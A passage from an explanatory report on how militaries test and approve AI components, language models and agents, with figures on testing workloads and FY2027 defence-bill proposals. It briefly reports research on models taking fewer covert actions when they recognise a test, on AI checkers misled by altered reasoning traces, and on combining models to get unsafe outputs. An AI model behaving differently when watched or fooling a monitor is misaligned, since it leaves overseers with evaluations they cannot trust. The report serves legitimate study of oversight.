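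When the count reaches 11, an official could restrict the drones to open country, go back to version 7 or ground the classifier. Going back is possible only if the programme kept version 7 and it still works with the current software. It also helps only if the update caused the problem, so version 7 may be no better if the cause is a change in the season or in the enemy's vehicles. The programme should decide beforehand who can give these orders. A sensible rule would let any commander restrict the classifier at once, but allow only the approving official to lift the restriction.

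### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem with software that developers want to keep retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each, and the risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a fresh review.

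A plan for the invented classifier might let the supplier retrain it on new images from the approved region, but would exclude new regions and new uses. Each version would have to pass a fresh independent test, meet a separate limit for ambulances and keep the operators' rejection rate at 90% or more. Version 8 should fail under this plan if the test contains enough ambulances.

Richard and colleagues list such plans among the methods that defence could borrow, but caution that methods from other fields remain untested in military command. One difference is that the FDA is independent of the manufacturer, whereas a programme office that approved its own plan would be setting the pass marks for a system it wants to deliver. An enemy may also repaint its lorries to deceive a classifier, a problem that doesn't arise when scanning for tumours. Nor does the plan reduce the amount of test data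 needed. A supplier that updated the invented classifier every month, with fresh test data each time, would need about 719,000 separate protected objects a year.

### Why general-purpose models don't fit the scheme

All of this assumes that the component's purpose can be written down. A large language model can summarise a report, translate an intercepted message, write code or suggest which bridge to attack, so an approval of the model as a whole has no definite operating envelope. An official can approve it only for particular tasks, but users can give it a new task by typing a sentence.

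A general-purpose model's reliability varies widely between tasks. An article on the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, about the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate AI, cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from 2025, so newer models have probably replaced those tested, but a single accuracy score would still be a poor guide to any particular use.

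A model's behaviour also depends on the standing instructions developers give it, the documents they connect it to and the software tools they let it use. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of software framework around a group of agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model. An approval therefore has to name the model version, instructions, documents, tools and settings, because changing any of them changes the approved system. A clerk who adds a paragraph to the standing instructions may unknowingly invalidate earlier tests. Repeated runs can also give different answers to the same question, even with settings that users expect to make the output identical, so testers have to ask each question several times.

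The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of tasks. Suppose a headquarters wants to use a model for 200 tasks and to show that it fails at each one less than once in 1,000 requests. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free answers per task, or 600,000 in all. If each answer takes an expert five minutes to check, the headquarters would need 50,000 hours of expert time. To finish within a month, it would need more than 300 experts working full time.

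Another model can do the checking, but that model also has to be tested. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which a model's verdicts changed when researchers reworded the marking instructions without changing their meaning. In another study, researchers altered an agent's recorded reasoning but not its actions, and the checker's false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using such checkers to decide what people should review, but are more doubtful about using them for certification.

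Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested, so test results may also be too favourable.

### Thirty days and no test manual

The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI". The department planned to extend it when suitable test procedures matured. As issued, the manual covers the hypothetical classifier, but not a language model that recommends targets or the learned controllers that flew the X-62A. The general rules for operational testing still apply to those systems, but they don't include a method for building an independent test set for a model that can produce any text.

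Thirteen months later, the Department of War's January 2026 strategy set a deadline rather than a method, making the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying them. Hegseth wrote that the department couldn't work with models that were months or years old.

The 30-day deadline is reasonable for some uses. A newer model is often more capable, and an old one may have known security faults. For drafting routine memos, 30 days of checking is probably enough. But the instruction does not distinguish between drafting memos and choosing targets. It would be easier to defend if the deadline applied only to making a model available for low-risk work, with separate approvals for anything that could hurt people. Suppliers could also give testers access before the public release, so that they had more than 30 days.

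The workload makes the deadline harder to meet. War on the Rocks reports that on 1 May 2026 the department increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each releases a new model every three months, testers will face 32 models a year, or one every 11 days. The article also says that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. It reports that the AI office's responsible-AI staff had begun to improve its test processes in the spring, but then lost people to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office. The Barrier Removal Board can waive a test requirement but can't provide missing test methods or the staff to apply them.

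The article argues, much as Schmidt and Guertin did, that rushed evaluation will slow adoption because operators avoid models they don't trust. Operators seem at least as likely to trust a model too much when it writes fluently and supplies exact coordinates, since its wrong answers can look right.

Automation could relieve some of the pressure. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a "harness", a standard rig for testing any supplier's model as soon as it appeared. According to Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, the harness would break complicated abilities into smaller measurable tasks, simulate failing networks, attack the models automatically and show what counts as a good score. It would also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the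 two working together.

That comparison is the most valuable part of the request. For the invented classifier, it would show whether operators make fewer mistakes with the classifier than without it, which the model's accuracy score doesn't measure. But a harness only runs the tests people give it, so someone who understands the mission must still write the questions and correct answers, and replace them before suppliers learn to train for them.

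Companies had until 24 March to respond. War on the Rocks wrote after July 2026 that the department had no independent benchmarking infrastructure and relied on benchmarks from suppliers. If that is right, the harness was not yet doing what the unit wanted it to do.

### What is known about military use

Official statements mostly describe plans rather than test results. In its January strategy, the Department of War called for GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading American models at every level of classification. It also ordered a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). According to Richard and colleagues, the department launched Agent Network in June 2026. The agents are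 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, and the department promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight.

War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The campaign lasted 38 days and, according to Pentagon data cited in the article, included 13,000 strikes. The article also cites a statement from Project Maven that targeting has since accelerated to 5,000 targets in a single day. The account of Claude's role comes from a commentary, not an official report, so it deserves more caution than the strike count.

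The numbers of targets and strikes do not show how many proposals were wrong. The article's accuracy figures come from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, in which Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. These figures measure object recognition and are too old and too narrow to show how well a language model ranks targets.

The pace does affect how much checking people can do. Suppose 20 officers are on duty at any time to review proposals. At 1,000 targets a day, one officer can spend almost 29 minutes on each proposal. At 5,000 a day, the time falls to less than six minutes. Intelligence officials have spoken of a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to the same article, which would leave 72 seconds for each. To keep the original 29 minutes at that pace, the headquarters would need 480 officers on duty. An approval based on officers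 having half an hour per proposal would not cover officers who have about a minute, even if the software were unchanged.

### Testing agents

Agents are harder still to approve, because they keep a memory and choose their own next step. Richard and colleagues studied what happens to ordinary test methods when the system under test is an agent that helps run military operations. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and worked out what each practice takes for granted. They found eight assumptions that agents weaken:

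| What testers usually assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and test a few examples of each | Two actions of the same kind can have very different consequences |
| They know what inputs it will receive | It chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The list of connected systems is fixed | Another agent or an ally's system joins after the approval |
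| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | It divides the goal into smaller ones and may reorder them |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents pass errors to each other or make incompatible plans |
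| A person can supervise it | It acts faster than the person can follow |

Their example for the first row is an agent that reassigns military units. It moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and an hour before the main attack begins, it moves the unit screening that attack. A tester who treats both moves as "unit reassignments" might sample the first, find nothing wrong and approve the agent for the second.

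The fifth row describes the most damaging case for change control. Suppose an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside observations, so after a month it may treat a guess from the first week as a fact. The version number is the same and nobody has declared a change, so no rule prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid, but the agent could then no longer keep the picture up to date, which is its purpose.

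Testing components separately can also mislead, because two approved components can be unsafe together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but from the two in combination 43% of the time. The attacker chose how to combine the models, so the result doesn't predict how often an ordinary team of agents would fail.

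Grading only an agent's final result can also hide failures. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time would make at least one mistake in about 40% of its runs, if the mistakes were independent. Many of those runs might still end with a plausible plan, even if the agent had queried the wrong database or sent an order it later cancelled. In practice, each step depends on the previous ones, so the mistakes aren't independent and testers can't calculate the overall success rate by multiplying the rates for individual steps.

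Richard and colleagues conclude that the public evidence can't support a broad claim that such an agent is safe, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. A claim might cover one role, such as advising a brigade on fuel supplies. Testers would judge the whole sequence of actions and measure how much it varies when the same test is repeated. A separate program could also check each proposed action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out. Like other run-time safeguards, it can enforce a rule such as "send no orders outside the brigade", but it can't easily check whether an order respects the commander's intent.

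They also propose keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as the official approved it. Testers occasionally give the twin and the agent in service the same real inputs and compare their answers. Suppose two fresh copies of an agent disagree on 10% of inputs through ordinary variation, and the agent in service disagrees with its twin on 16%. With 500 inputs, that is 80 disagreements where the testers expected 50, which is very unlikely to be chance. With only 50 inputs, it is eight instead of five, and chance would produce a result at least that high about one time in eight. An official can conclude from a clear difference that the old test results describe a different system, but not which of the two is wrong, since the agent in service may have learned something useful.

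The approval would then last until a specified event ended it, such as a measured change in behaviour or the arrival of a new agent in the team. A named person would be responsible for each remaining uncertainty. Event-based expiry suits agents better than a fixed date because an agent can change a great deal in a week of heavy use. However, nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new approval, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved question.

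Their evidence is limited because they inferred the problems from documents and from the properties of agents, without testing any agent themselves. They found their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the methods they recommend come from preprints, and nobody has tried those methods in military command. The largest gap is that they left out methods for testing human supervision, which would require experiments with operators. This matters because the Pentagon and other armed forces rely on human supervision in almost every promise they make about these systems.

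### The proposals in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress has considered both speeding up approvals and collecting better evidence of failures. In May 2026, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee presented three relevant proposals as part of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

The first was a rapid deployment framework, which would write the 30-day goal into law. It would apply to models on centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department, so it would presumably cover GenAI.mil but not a platform that serves a single weapon programme. The AI office would keep a register of each model's versions, performance and security. Deployment would still have to comply with every applicable test rule, but this safeguard is weaker than it appears as long as the department's main manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative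 models.

The second was a programme for reporting AI incidents. It would cover actual harm, serious losses of performance, operation outside approved limits, and near misses that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If an operator of the invented classifier rejected a proposal to strike an ambulance, that would probably count as a near miss. For certain incidents, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before anyone continued to use the system. Contractors and staff who reported problems in good faith would be protected from retaliation, which might reassure a supplier that is afraid to admit a weakness. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031.

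The third was the update to policy on autonomous weapons, which would also cover AI that influences decisions to use force. The new policies would have to include procedures for fielding a system quickly after a material change to its software, model, data or operational context, and a timetable for reviewing systems already approved. This comes closest to tying an approval to a specific version, operating envelope and use. However, the wording emphasises speed and lets the Pentagon decide which changes are material.

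The deployment framework and the incident programme were in the bill that the full committee approved on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House passed its version on 22 July with incident reporting included, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill. The Senate bill takes a different approach to agents. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes a provision that directs the Pentagon to set up a department-wide system for deploying and using them.

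Negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a joint text in November. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine, who expected Congress to settle it at the same time as the defence spending bill. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the final package might appear within days. Until then, the deployment framework and the incident programme remained proposals that the negotiators could keep, change or drop separately. If they kept only the framework, the Pentagon would have to report to Congress each year on how quickly it deploys new models, but not on how often they go wrong.
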